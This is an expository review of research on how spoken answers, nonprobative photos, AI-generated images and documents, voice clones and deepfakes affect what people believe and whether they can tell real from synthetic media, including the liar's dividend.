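Speech can also change decisions when the information is uncertain. In *Voicing Uncertainty*, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) asked 218 people to decide whether to salt the roads on 12 imaginary winter evenings. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $3,000, so it made sense to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in three. Participants saw the forecast as a graph, read it in a paragraph shown with an unlabelled graph, or heard one of six synthetic voices read the same paragraph while the unlabelled graph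 was shown.

Listeners more often took the risky option of leaving the roads unsalted when a freeze was likely. They also salted unnecessarily more often than one would expect if the format made no difference, so speech seems to have made their decisions worse in general, not just riskier. Even so, they were more confident than people who read the paragraph (85.5% compared with 82.4%). Trust, which the researchers measured as clarity, accuracy and usefulness, did not differ significantly between the formats. Speech had raised trust in an earlier experiment by Stokes's team, but that forecast was purely spoken and used only one voice. The unlabelled graph in the later study may explain the different result, since 11% of participants disliked it or found it confusing.

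Other research suggests that speech can make risks seem smaller relative to benefits. In three experiments described by the University of Chicago, people thought the benefits of an unfamiliar technology outweighed its risks by a larger margin when they heard about it than when they read about it.

### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four main reasons why a spoken answer might seem more credible than a written one, but none fits all the results. The simplest is that listeners can't look back at what was said earlier. When they hear that 80% of people with appendicitis lack the typical symptoms, they can no longer check the list of symptoms. This fits what González and colleagues found, as their listeners struggled with a paragraph but not with a sentence. A replay button may not help much, because listeners in the salting experiment could replay the forecast but typically played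 it only once. But this explanation doesn't fit *Believing Anthropomorphism*, where listeners could see the whole text and still rated it as more accurate.

Another possibility is that people fail to notice when a voice gives no source. In Gaiser and Utz's first experiment, readers rated unsourced answers 5.37, close to the 5.30 for answers from a disreputable source and below the 5.65 for those from a reputable one. Listeners rated unsourced answers 5.79, almost the same as the 5.80 for answers from a reputable source. *Before buying a voice assistant for Christmas, you should worry about misinformation* (Utz, 2024) presents this contrast as a finding of both experiments. In the second experiment, listeners again rated unsourced answers much like those from a reputable source, but readers no longer rated unsourced answers lower, and the interaction between source and format was not significant.

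Listeners marked down an answer from a disreputable source about as much as readers did, which suggests that a voice assistant should name its sources, at least for factual questions. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of written AI answers, naming the source raised trust more than other kinds of explanation did for factual and technical questions, but people largely ignored it for subjective ones. Missing sources cannot fully explain the gap between listeners and readers, because González and colleagues named the Wikipedia article in every spoken explanation and their listeners still did worse than readers when the explanations were longer.

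Listening may also take effort that people would otherwise spend on checking. In both experiments by Anderl and colleagues, people found speech harder to process than text but reported about the same mental effort. Those who found the information easier to process also found it more credible, as theories of processing fluency predict, so the difficulty of listening should have made Alexa less credible, not more. Effort could still explain why people miss errors, especially in long answers, but it does not easily explain why adding a voice to visible text raises accuracy ratings.

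The remaining explanation is that people bring the habits of human conversation to a machine, including the normal assumption that the other person is trying to tell the truth. Anderl and colleagues' participants felt more social presence with the two agents than with the encyclopedia, and those who felt more of it gave higher credibility ratings. This may explain why both agents seemed more credible than the encyclopedia, but not why Alexa seemed more credible than ChatGPT in the first experiment, because the typed chatbot produced at least as much social presence as the voice. The evidence is also correlational, since the researchers did not vary social presence separately from the format.

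Listeners do not always trust a speaker who leaves something out. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* describes an experiment in which people considered eating at a restaurant whose inspection grade was missing. They reacted more negatively, and mentioned the missing grade more often, when it was withheld in a conversation than when it was withheld in a listing on the review site Yelp. They mentioned it even more often when the conversation included a pause. People may therefore accept an unsourced answer from a smart speaker because nothing in the exchange draws attention to the missing source.

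A combination of causes fits the results better than any single cause. Conversation seems to make false statements more believable even in writing, and speech adds a further difficulty when an answer is long or contradicts itself. The small effect of adding a voice to visible text is the hardest to explain. An experiment could test whether conversational habits are responsible by comparing a human-sounding voice with an obviously mechanical one reading the same text.

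### Newer assistants and better sound

Most of these experiments used Alexa or other synthetic voices that predate current speech models, and participants usually watched or listened rather than asking their own questions. In a more recent experiment by Tessitore and colleagues (2026), people completed story-based tasks with ChatGPT by text or speech. Speech did not significantly change how truthful, useful or easy to use they found it, or how much they doubted its accuracy. Only one item, on general trust in technological systems, was rated higher with speech (p = 0.019).

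The positive result is weak evidence because the questionnaire had nine items, and if the answers to them were unrelated, there would be a 37% chance of at least one such result by luck. The null result for truthfulness is also weak. The reported effect size and p-value imply only about 65 participants if each person used one version, too few to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, the size Gaiser and Utz found. The spoken and written answers may also have differed in content. In a comparison by the technology site Tom's Guide, ChatGPT Voice condensed advice into one paragraph, while the typed version gave rules, templates and the reasoning behind them.

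Clearer sound could make newer assistants more credible. Newman and Schwarz studied recordings of speakers and concluded that audio quality affects how credible a speaker seems. Schwarz told the university news site USC Today that anything that makes people stumble makes information seem less true. This is the same idea of processing fluency, but here the comparison is between two recordings rather than between speech and text. A poor telephone line could therefore make a correct answer seem doubtful.

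Human speakers often reveal something through their delivery, such as by slowing down and hesitating before more surprising words (*When Misinformation Speaks and Converses*, 2026). In the experiment by González and colleagues, about half of the people who heard only bare answers said they would have liked the voice to change with the system's certainty. Similarly, Stokes and colleagues slowed words such as "could potentially" in their forecasts to 65% of normal speed and lowered their pitch. Listeners were still more confident than readers, but the experiment had no version at normal speed, so it cannot show whether the slower words made listeners any more cautious.

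## Does a picture make a claim seem true?

A picture can make people more likely to believe a claim even when the picture gives no evidence for it. Psychologists call this the truthiness effect, after the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for truth that comes from the gut.

The psychologist Eryn Newman and her colleagues first reported the effect in 2012. In *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (2015), Newman, Garry and colleagues repeated it with trivia so hard that people usually get only about half right. One claim was that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. Some people saw it alone, some beside a photo of macadamia nuts and some beside a photo of a rubbish bin, and all had to answer "true" or "false" quickly. In the first experiment, with 208 people, a photo of a claim's subject made people more inclined to answer "true"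 than no photo did, by 0.20 standard deviations. Unrelated photos, such as the bin, made no significant difference.

King-Nyberg (2025), in *The Photo-Truthiness Effect*, describes a 2012 study in which people judged whether celebrities were alive. Half of the names came with a photo of the person at work, and these photos made people more likely to agree that a celebrity was alive. When another group judged whether the same celebrities were dead, the photos made them more likely to agree that a celebrity was dead. A photo of a politician at a podium suggests, if anything, that he is alive, so what the photos showed cannot by itself explain both results.

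The 2012 experiments also showed that the effect does not require a picture. A few written words describing the photo, such as the person's hair colour and occupation and the word "podium", worked about as well as the photo itself. Truthiness is therefore not a purely cross-modal effect. A photo of macadamia nuts changes the modality but also adds details that the bare sentence lacks, and those details may account for most of the effect.

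### Readier to believe, but no better at judging

An invented example illustrates the effect on people's judgement. Suppose that, without photos, people answer "true" to 70% of true claims and 50% of false ones, and that with photos these figures rise to 76% and 57%. Discrimination (d') and response bias (c) would then be as follows.

| | "True" to true claims | "True" to false claims | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
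| Without a photo | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 |
| With a photo | 76% | 57% | 0.53 | −0.44 |

With photos, z(0.76) is 0.71 and z(0.57) is 0.18, so d' hardly changes while c falls from −0.26 to −0.44. People are now more willing to judge any claim true, but no better at telling true claims from false ones. Newman and colleagues found this pattern in real experiments, where photos shifted c but had no consistent effect on d'. Gaiser and Utz's smart speaker, by contrast, mainly made false answers more credible.

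Whether a greater readiness to believe helps or harms people's accuracy depends on how many of the claims are false. If 90 out of 100 claims are true, the people in the example judge 68 correctly without photos and about 73 with them. If 90 out of 100 are false, they judge 52 correctly without photos and about 46 with them. The same tendency could therefore help readers of a good encyclopedia and mislead people whose news feed is full of invented stories.

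### How large and how reliable the effect is

The shift in the example is larger than researchers usually find. King-Nyberg reviewed a selection of studies and put the typical effect at about 0.20 standard deviations, but warned that nobody had done a formal meta-analysis and that journals may have favoured positive results. In one of King-Nyberg's own experiments, 202 students answered "true" to 66% of the claims with a photo and 63% of those without.

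That experiment was one of six, all preregistered, that tested whether the effect grows when people can no longer see the photo. In the standard procedure, people may realise that the photo is influencing them and discount it. King-Nyberg therefore split the task into two phases. In most of the experiments, people first read the claims, half of which came with a related photo, and reported only what kind of photo, if any, each claim had. After five to ten minutes of other tasks, they judged the same claims with no photos shown. Photos still made claims seem truer, but separating them from the judgement did not significantly increase the effect in any experiment.

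Reading a claim twice had a much larger effect than seeing a photo. In King-Nyberg's experiment, students who had already read the claims in an earlier phase answered "true" 73% of the time, compared with 56% for those who saw them only once. This 17-percentage-point difference is more than five times the effect of the photos. An AI system that repeats a false claim over several conversations might therefore make it more believable than one that illustrates it once, though the experiment tested trivia on a screen rather than conversations.

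Some experiments have not found the photo effect. In King-Nyberg's fifth experiment, it was not significant even among the 138 students who followed the standard procedure. Pulm, Gast and Rummel (2024), in *A picture corrects a thousand words*, did not find it in 98 people, either immediately or after 48 hours. Neither result is strong evidence that the effect does not exist. King-Nyberg calculated that the standard procedure needs about 255 people for a 90% chance of detecting it. On the same assumptions, an experiment with 98 people has only about an even chance. Still, these results suggest that the effect is too small to notice in most everyday situations, where a person sees a handful of claims rather than dozens.

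After some answers, Pulm and colleagues told people whether the statement was true. This feedback helped them tell true statements from false ones, especially when a photo came with it. A photo beside a correction may therefore help, although feedback also made people more likely to answer "true" in general.

The evidence that truthiness lasts is mixed. In *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013), people judged claims such as "The Mona Lisa has no eyebrows", half of them with photos. They judged the same claims again 48 hours later, this time without photos, and the effect was about as large as before. But some people may have remembered and repeated their first answers. The two-phase procedure avoids this problem because nobody judged the truth of a claim while its photo was visible. It shows that a photo can still influence people after it is gone,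 but only over a delay of minutes.

The effect also seems to depend on comparison, with photos making some claims easier to take in than others the person sees. When Newman and colleagues gave each person only claims with related photos, only claims with unrelated photos or only claims without photos, the three groups did not differ. But comparing separate groups is less sensitive, as King-Nyberg points out, so the study may have missed a small effect. If the comparison does matter, an AI assistant that illustrates every answer might gain no credibility from its pictures, while one that illustrates only some answers could make those seem truer than the rest.

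### Easier to picture, or mistaken for evidence

Truthiness has two main explanations. The fluency explanation is that a photo makes a claim easier to picture and understand, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. The illusory-evidence explanation is that people assume whoever added the photo meant it to support the claim, so they treat it as weak evidence. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because both predict that a photo of a thermometer will make a claim about thermometers seem more true.

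In *When photos backfire*, Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) used comparisons to test whether people treat photos as evidence or whether photos affect belief by changing how easily people understand a claim (fluency). In two experiments, they asked 1,200 people to judge predictions for three months later, such as "Shrimp will have increased more in price than roses". Each prediction came with a photo of the first item, a photo of the second item or no photo. If people treat photos as evidence, a photo of either item should make the prediction seem truer. People usually understand a comparison by thinking about the first item and then checking it against the second, so under the fluency explanation a photo of shrimp should make the prediction easier to understand and a photo of roses should make it harder.

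The researchers also varied how easy the items were to picture. Half the participants judged familiar goods like shrimp and roses, and the other half judged obscure ones like betel and leghorn.

| Share of "true" answers | No photo | Photo of first item | Photo of second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, obscure goods | 52.6% | 61.5% | 49.7% |
| Experiment 1, familiar goods | 53.6% | 54.0% | 45.8% |
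| Experiment 2, obscure goods | 51.0% | 58.0% | 52.1% |
| Experiment 2, familiar goods | 52.3% | 53.8% | 47.0% |

A photo of the first item increased belief only when the goods were obscure, by 9 percentage points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. People can already picture shrimp, so a photo helped little. A photo of the second item reduced belief only when the goods were familiar, by 8 and 5 points, presumably because it interrupted an otherwise easy comparison. The illusory-evidence explanation does not predict the reductions or the difference between familiar and obscure goods.

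A defender of that explanation could reply that a photo makes the item it shows seem important, and so more likely to rise in price. This would explain why a photo of roses makes a rise in the price of shrimp seem less likely. But as Zhang and colleagues note, it would not explain why each effect appeared with only one kind of goods. A more serious weakness is that they inferred, rather than measured, how easy the predictions were to process. They also used claims about future prices, which nobody could know, so people had little except a feeling to base their judgments on.

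If the fluency explanation is right, the picture of a doctor handing over a box of capsules should do little to make people believe that antibiotics help against flu, since almost everyone can already picture antibiotics. The same picture might have more effect if the claim were about a drug with an unfamiliar name. A picture of the wrong thing could even make a claim less believable. For example, if an assistant says that a new antiviral works better than bed rest and shows somebody resting in bed, people might believe the statement slightly less.

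### AI-generated pictures beside false headlines

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) notes that people are more likely to believe both true and false statements when an image accompanies them, citing an experiment with nonprobative photos in a simulated social media feed. GPT-4V could analyse images but not make them, and OpenAI was concerned that it could write text to fit images supplied by other models. OpenAI did not measure whether such combinations changed anyone's beliefs, and cautioned that the risk would also depend on who used them and how widely they spread.

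Image generators have since made it easy to produce pictures that appear to show the event a headline reports, such as a fire at a famous building. A real photograph of the fire would be good evidence for the headline, whereas a photo of macadamia nuts is nonprobative because it has no bearing on their evolutionary family. The illusory-evidence explanation accounts poorly for the shrimp and rose examples, but it could well apply to these generated pictures.

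In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) report a preregistered experiment with 212 Americans. They wrote a false headline for each of 20 photograph-like images made with the generator Midjourney, and mixed these with 20 true headlines and real news photos. The headlines were about animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena rather than politics or health, on which people often have strong opinions. Participants first rated how realistic and surprising each image was, then saw the headline and rated how much evidence the image gave for it. Later they saw each pair again and rated how much they believed the headline, from 0 to 10.

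People believed a false headline more when they found its image realistic and thought the image gave strong evidence. Belief was 0.36 points higher for each additional point of realism and 0.29 points higher for each additional point of evidence strength. How surprising the image was made no difference. On average, participants rated their belief in the false headlines at 4.14 and in the true ones at 4.81, so they could barely tell them apart.

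These numbers do not measure how much belief the images caused, because everyone saw every headline with an image. The researchers also wrote each headline to fit its image instead of pairing the same headline with a realistic and an unrealistic picture, so plausible scenes would tend to come with plausible headlines. The link with evidence is especially uncertain because participants rated the evidence after reading the headline, and someone who already found a story likely may have rated its picture more generously. The link with realism is more reliable because participants rated realism before they saw the headline.

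Corrections worked well even against convincing images. When Guo and colleagues told people which headlines were false, average belief in them fell from 4.14 to 2.13, and realistic images did not make people hold on to false headlines more. However, participants received a clear correction for every headline, which rarely happens to people scrolling through a feed.

### Pictures seen more than once

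People who follow the news often see the same picture many times, and this repetition can make it seem more credible. Psychologists have long known that repetition makes written statements seem truer. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, followed this effect over time in 567 people. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Registered report*, tested whether it also occurs with pictures. Participants looked at real photographs and AI-generated images, then rated the credibility of a mix of repeated and new images. They rated the repeated images as more credible than the new ones, whether real or generated.

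In Tel Aviv University's *Seeing Is Believing?*, participants judged whether each image showed an actual object or event, not whether a claim beside it was true. Repetition led them to answer "real" more often for both real and generated images, so it seems to have shifted their inclination to say "real" rather than made them better or worse at telling the difference. Photos similarly make people more inclined to answer "true" when judging claims.

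Repetition had a stronger effect on participants who generally found images less credible, so distrusting pictures did not protect them from it. Grinfeld suggests that cautious people may rely more on repetition as a sign of truth. A simpler possible explanation is that people who already rate most images as highly credible have little room to raise their ratings.

Repetition can make a false story with a generated picture seem truer in two ways, because people see both the claim and the image again. King-Nyberg's results suggest that the repeated claim could matter more than the picture, but those photos were nonprobative, meaning they gave no evidence for or against the claim. A picture that seems to show the event might have a larger effect of its own.

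### Receipts, notices and screenshots as false evidence

Recent image generators can also produce long passages of legible text in a convincing layout. A user could ask for a leaflet that appears to come from a health agency, with a logo and reference number, and that recommends antibiotics for flu. The claim is then part of the picture instead of separate text beside it.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SYNCRED-BENCH*, call this problem synthetic credibility. They define it by two features that such images imitate. Credible form is the look of a trusted kind of document, such as a news page, an official notice, a receipt, a chat window, a chart or an exam certificate. Credible circulation consists of the traces a genuine document picks up as people copy and share it. A generated notice may have the shadows of a scan, the curved paper of a phone photo or the blur of an image that many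 people have forwarded. These flaws can make a fake more convincing because they suggest that somebody once held the original and provide an innocent explanation for any oddities in the picture.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Claims, Credible Images*, call the same process "evidentiary credibility transfer". The generator applies the visual conventions of a trusted source to a false statement, making it look like evidence. They distinguish formats that seem to exist in the physical world, such as newspapers, textbook pages and notices on a wall, from digital formats such as social media posts, phone alerts and chat records.

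Ye and colleagues asked 20 people to rate 1,000 generated images from 1 to 5 for how closely they resembled authentic evidence. The raters considered the layout, lettering and visible mistakes, without knowing how the researchers had made the images. Images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 received consistently high ratings across formats. However, the raters saw no genuine documents, so it isn't clear how much higher a real notice or receipt would have scored. They also judged how authentic the images looked, not whether the statements in them were true.

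People find these images hard to identify. When Yang and colleagues asked 20 university students to sort generated documents and screenshots from real ones, the students individually caught 60% of the fakes but also flagged 36% of the real images as fake. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested the kind of photographs people submit in legal disputes, such as pictures of damaged goods. Accuracy was 65% overall and no better than chance for images from the two strongest generators. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a large study of whether ordinary users find the documents credible, and neither they nor Ye's team measured what people believed afterwards. It is therefore unknown how many people a fake leaflet would convince that antibiotics treat flu.

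There is still good reason to expect a larger effect than from a nonprobative photo. Someone who believes a claim about macadamia nuts because of a photo of macadamia nuts has reasoned badly, and might avoid the mistake by thinking more carefully. In King-Nyberg's data, photos tended to influence quick answers more than slow ones, which offers some support for this. Someone who trusts a fake health agency leaflet is reasoning well, since a genuine one would be good evidence. Their mistake is about where the leaflet came from, and they may never discover it by thinking hard about what the leaflet says.

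A better defence is to check the claim somewhere the image's maker does not control. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) gives examples: accounts staff can compare a screenshot of a bank transfer with their own ledger, a lawyer can compare a picture of a contract with the signed original, and anyone who receives an official notice can ask the institution that supposedly issued it. A patient with the leaflet could look for the same advice on the agency's website or ask a pharmacist. Such a check takes a few minutes, far longer than the seconds a generator needs to produce another leaflet.

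## Can people tell synthetic voices, faces and videos from real ones?

*As good as chance*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier research) of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, found that people correctly told deepfakes from real content 55.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. It defines a deepfake broadly as any AI-generated content made to seem real, including text.

| | Average accuracy | Confidence interval | Number of results |
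|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% | 15 |

The meta-analysis describes performance as "at chance" for all four, because every interval includes 50%. But the interval for audio is so wide that listeners could be doing worse than chance or catching most fakes. An average near 50% can also come from mixing easy fakes with hard ones. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which people were right about 71% of the easy deepfake videos and only 25% of the very difficult ones. The second score is well below the 50% expected from guessing because the very difficult fakes convinced most people.

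In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) combined 51 experiments on still faces, covering 13,197 people. Average accuracy was 56.1%, barely different from the 55.5% above, but this estimate was precise enough to rule out 50%, so they conclude that people do better than chance. At either accuracy, people get more than four in ten items wrong. Results varied widely between studies.

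Some of these differences come from the age of the generators. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults recognised about 71% of images from early Midjourney models but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. An average over many years of research is therefore a poor guide to how well people can detect the output of any particular generator.

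Most errors are fakes mistaken for real. In the meta-analysis of 56 papers, people had a 39% chance of detecting a fake.

### Cloned voices

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played single sentences to three groups of 50 listeners in the UK. The synthetic voices came from ElevenLabs. Some were clones, each based on about four minutes of a real person's speech, and others were generic voices that imitated no specific person.

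Listeners who heard generic synthetic voices and real ones judged 41% of the generic voices and 81% of the real ones to be human. For listeners who heard clones and real voices, the figures were 58% and 62%. Their d', a measure of how well they could tell the two apart, was 0.10, not significantly above zero. The groups were small, but a third group, which heard all three kinds, showed the same pattern, judging 70% of the clones, 72% of the real voices and 39% of the generic ones to be human. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from every recording, including the real ones, which may have removed some signs of a human speaker. In Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, Lavan said that making the clones required little expertise and hardly any money.

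Listeners did somewhat better in a larger experiment with the same company's cloning tool. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 speakers and asked 300 people whether individual clips were real or AI-generated. The listeners were right about 61% of the clones and 67% of the real clips. Longer clips and unscripted speech were easier to judge, which may be one reason Lavan's listeners, who heard one scripted sentence per voice, did worse. Barrington's listeners had also heard two examples of each kind before they started.

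Another 304 people heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. When both clips were real recordings of one speaker, the median listener answered "same person" every time. When one clip was a clone of that speaker's voice, the median listener did so 83% of the time, compared with 11% for clips of two real people with similar voices.

Recognising a speaker and judging whether a voice is natural are different tasks. Listeners recognise a speaker by comparing features such as pitch, timbre and accent with another sample or a memory, but they judge naturalness by listening for odd timing, misplaced emphasis or sounds that no person would make. A clone might therefore sound like a customer's bank manager even if it is slightly stilted, while a generic AI voice might be flawless without resembling anyone the customer knows. People on the phone usually think about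 who is calling rather than whether the voice is synthetic, and fraudsters exploit this by cloning the voices of relatives or managers.

The 80% doesn't estimate how many people would fall for such a call. The listeners were comparing strangers' voices and nobody was asking them for money, whereas people know a relative's voice well. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that most voice tests use short, neutral clips without context, and instead places real and synthetic voices in phone scam scripts.

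### Which voices and faces seem dominant or trustworthy

Lavan and colleagues asked the first two groups to rate, from 0 to 100, how dominant and trustworthy each voice sounded, before telling anyone that some of the voices were synthetic.

| | Dominance: synthetic | Dominance: real | Trustworthiness: synthetic | Trustworthiness: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic voices | 58.1 | 40.4 | 57.9 | 53.8 |
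| Voice clones | 49.4 | 44.0 | 58.9 | 57.1 |

Generic synthetic voices and voice clones both sounded more dominant than real voices. Only the generic voices sounded significantly more trustworthy, by about 4 points. The difference of nearly 2 points for clones could easily be due to chance (p = 0.133). Listeners later found the generic voices easier to identify as synthetic than the clones, so a voice does not have to pass as human to seem trustworthy.

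Earlier studies, by contrast, tended to find that listeners rated human voices as more likeable and trustworthy than synthetic ones. Better technology is a plausible reason for the change, since researchers had linked the low ratings to unnatural speech. In related work that Lavan and colleagues describe, clones also seemed warmer and more competent than the original speakers, but only to people who did not know those speakers. These findings do not show that people would believe more of what a synthetic voice told them, because listeners heard sentences such as one about how a rainbow divides white light and rated the speaker rather than the statement.

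Some researchers have found that people rate synthetic faces as more trustworthy than real ones. Others have found that people judge synthetic faces to be real more often than real ones, a result known as hyperrealism, though it does not appear in every experiment. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues showed 2,203 students 100 real faces and 100 faces from an older generator, StyleGAN2. The students judged 69% of the synthetic faces and 67% of the real ones to be real, so they could not tell them apart but hardly favoured the synthetic ones. Across the experiments that Stockner and colleagues reviewed, people were more accurate on real faces than on synthetic ones. Lavan's team found no hyperrealism for voices on average, though a few clones sounded more real than the people they imitated.

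### Adding sound to a picture

In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, people were slightly better at telling real videos from synthetic ones when the videos had sound. The 1,276 participants sorted real from synthetic items in an imitation of a social media news feed. Their accuracy was 49.4% for images, 50.7% for silent video, 53.7% for audio and 54.5% for video with sound.

Thirty clips appeared with sound in one survey and without it in another. People judged 55.9% of them correctly with sound and 50.7% without. The effect is small, about 0.11 standard deviations, and the researchers made the comparison after the fact, but it is more informative than the averages because the pictures were identical. Sound helped even when people didn't understand the language, though slightly less, so the benefit can't come only from following the words.

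Some of the benefit probably comes from flaws in synthetic speech. People caught 49% of the fakes when both the picture and the voice were synthetic, but only 43.4% when a synthetic picture came with genuine sound. A real recording with an altered face and the original voice may therefore be harder to detect than a fully synthetic video, at least if these clips were otherwise similar.

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that people were worse at judging whether a political speech was real when they only read a transcript than when they could hear it, with or without a picture. They also found deepfakes with computer-generated speech harder to identify than those voiced by an actor. Barrington and colleagues add that sound alone was less useful than sound with video. Accuracy in this research reached 80% or more, but most viewers already knew how the politicians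 looked and spoke.

This does not necessarily contradict the smart speaker experiments, in which Gaiser and Utz found that hearing an answer made false information more believable. Those listeners were judging whether a statement was true, not whether a recording was genuine. A synthetic voice could reveal that a video is fake and still make it harder to notice an error in what the speaker says.

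Pehlivanoglu and colleagues compared how well people and computer programs tell real faces and videos from fake ones. One program classified 97% of the faces correctly, compared with 49% for students. With ten-second videos of people talking, a different program was right 49% of the time, and 1,901 students were right 63% of the time. The video program labelled 86% of the real videos as fake, and its developers had not trained it on this collection of clips. Good results on one kind of fake therefore do not guarantee good results on another. The students' higher score for videos does not prove that movement makes fakes easier to detect, because different software had made the fake faces and videos. About half of the students watched the videos without sound, but all the clips had their original voices, so even those who heard the sound had no synthetic voice to detect.

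### Newer video generators and live calls

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 US adults with silent clips of everyday scenes, half real and half generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Accuracy was 62.5%, with a d' of 0.66 and almost no bias towards either answer. This is well above the 50.7% for silent video in the news feed experiment, although the generators were newer. People may have done better because each clip looped until they answered. The researchers also chose the clips using a pilot test of difficulty, and a harder selection would have lowered the score.

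On average, participants predicted their own scores roughly correctly, expecting to get 62% right, but they ranked themselves almost 13 percentile points too high relative to other people. Those who were overconfident about individual clips were more inclined to call videos human-made and more willing to share them. The study doesn't show that this overconfidence causes sharing, because some people may give high ratings on every scale.

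Researchers can avoid choosing clips arbitrarily by making a synthetic version of each real one. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) did this by giving Veo 3.1 the first frame and description of each real video. Both experiments used generators from 2025, so they cannot show how well people would do with systems released in late 2026.

There is even less evidence about live video calls. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested automatic identity checks on 108 webcam sessions recorded by six volunteers, 72 of them with software that replaced the volunteer's face in real time. It did not test whether another person on the call would notice the swap. Unlike a viewer of a recorded clip, a person on a call can ask the other to turn sideways or answer an unexpected question. But someone busy with the conversation may not think to ask, and may blame strange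 movements on a poor connection.

### Learning to spot fakes

Training and assistance improve detection somewhat. In *As good as chance*, average accuracy was 65.1% in tests that used feedback, AI support or exaggerated flaws, and Stockner and colleagues found 62.2% accuracy in experiments that tried to improve the detection of synthetic faces. Macdonald (2026) reports in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* that training people to look for particular visual cues nearly doubled their accuracy at spotting such faces. Many fakes could still go undetected, since the students in *Is this real?* caught only 31%, and doubling this would bring them to 62%.

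Training works less reliably for speech. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic voices, but the listeners did not get better at telling them from real ones. Training also has to improve people's ability to tell real from synthetic, rather than just make them suspicious.

### Doubts about genuine recordings

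Even in tests where people accept many fakes, they also reject a quarter or more of the genuine items.

| | Fakes taken for real | Real items called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video, *As Good as a Coin Toss* | 61% | 35% |
| Still faces, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 69% | 33% |
| Videos, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 50% | 25% |
| Clones and real voices only, Lavan and colleagues | 58% | 38% |
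| Clones and real voices, Barrington and colleagues | 39% | 33% |

How often people mistake real recordings for fakes depends heavily on the material, and also on what else they see or hear. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), participants called between about 2% and 28% of the real clips fake, depending on the category of video. In a study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners called 19% of 40 real recordings AI-generated when the other voices were generic, and 38% of the same recordings when the others were clones. All these tests told people to look for fakes, so the figures probably overstate how often people doubt a recording in everyday life.

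In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) repeated an online listening game from 2021 to examine whether such doubts are growing, this time with 1,768 players and 138 speech systems. Accuracy on fakes hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to detect, with 61.3% accuracy. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust real speech but have not become worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

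Their numbers support only part of this conclusion. If players had only become more suspicious, they would also have caught more fakes. If they could still tell real from synthetic speech as well as in 2021 (a d' of 1.21), a fall in accuracy to 64.1% on real speech should have come with a rise to about 80% on fakes. Accuracy on fakes stayed near 71%, so d' must have dropped to about 0.92, while c moved from 0 to 0.10, a slight bias towards answering "fake". Players therefore seem to have become worse at telling real from synthetic speech, as well as a little more suspicious.

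The comparison between the years is also imperfect because the 2026 game used newer fakes and at least some newer genuine recordings, and its players chose to take part. Lavan's results suggest another explanation, that better fakes in the game made players less sure that the real voices were real. It is still unclear whether people have become more distrustful of voices outside such tests.

### The liar's dividend

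When people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend in 2019. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2023), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested it with real scandals in which American politicians had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. Participants read or watched a report, and some then read a false denial attributed to the politician. One kind of denial stressed how much misinformation was circulating, and another accused opponents of inventing the story.

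Both denials raised support for the politician across party lines when used against written reports, and they raised it more than silence or an apology did. They were largely ineffective against video, although there was some sign that accusing opponents helped. The denials did not reduce general trust in the media.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that politicians can benefit from falsely calling a real video a deepfake. They showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, along with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement that either called the video a deepfake or apologised. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, but 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. The deepfake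 claim also made people more likely to think the video had been manipulated. It had no direct effect on trust in the media, although people who thought the video was fake tended to trust the media less.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments used different comparisons. Schiff's team compared denials of videos with silence, while Grohmann's team compared them with an apology, which admits that the politician was drunk. In the Grohmann team's statistical model, doubts about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the denial's advantage over the apology (0.20 of 1.22 points). Much of the rest may reflect harm from apologising rather than a benefit from lying. An experiment that tested a denial, an apology and silence after the same video could separate these effects.

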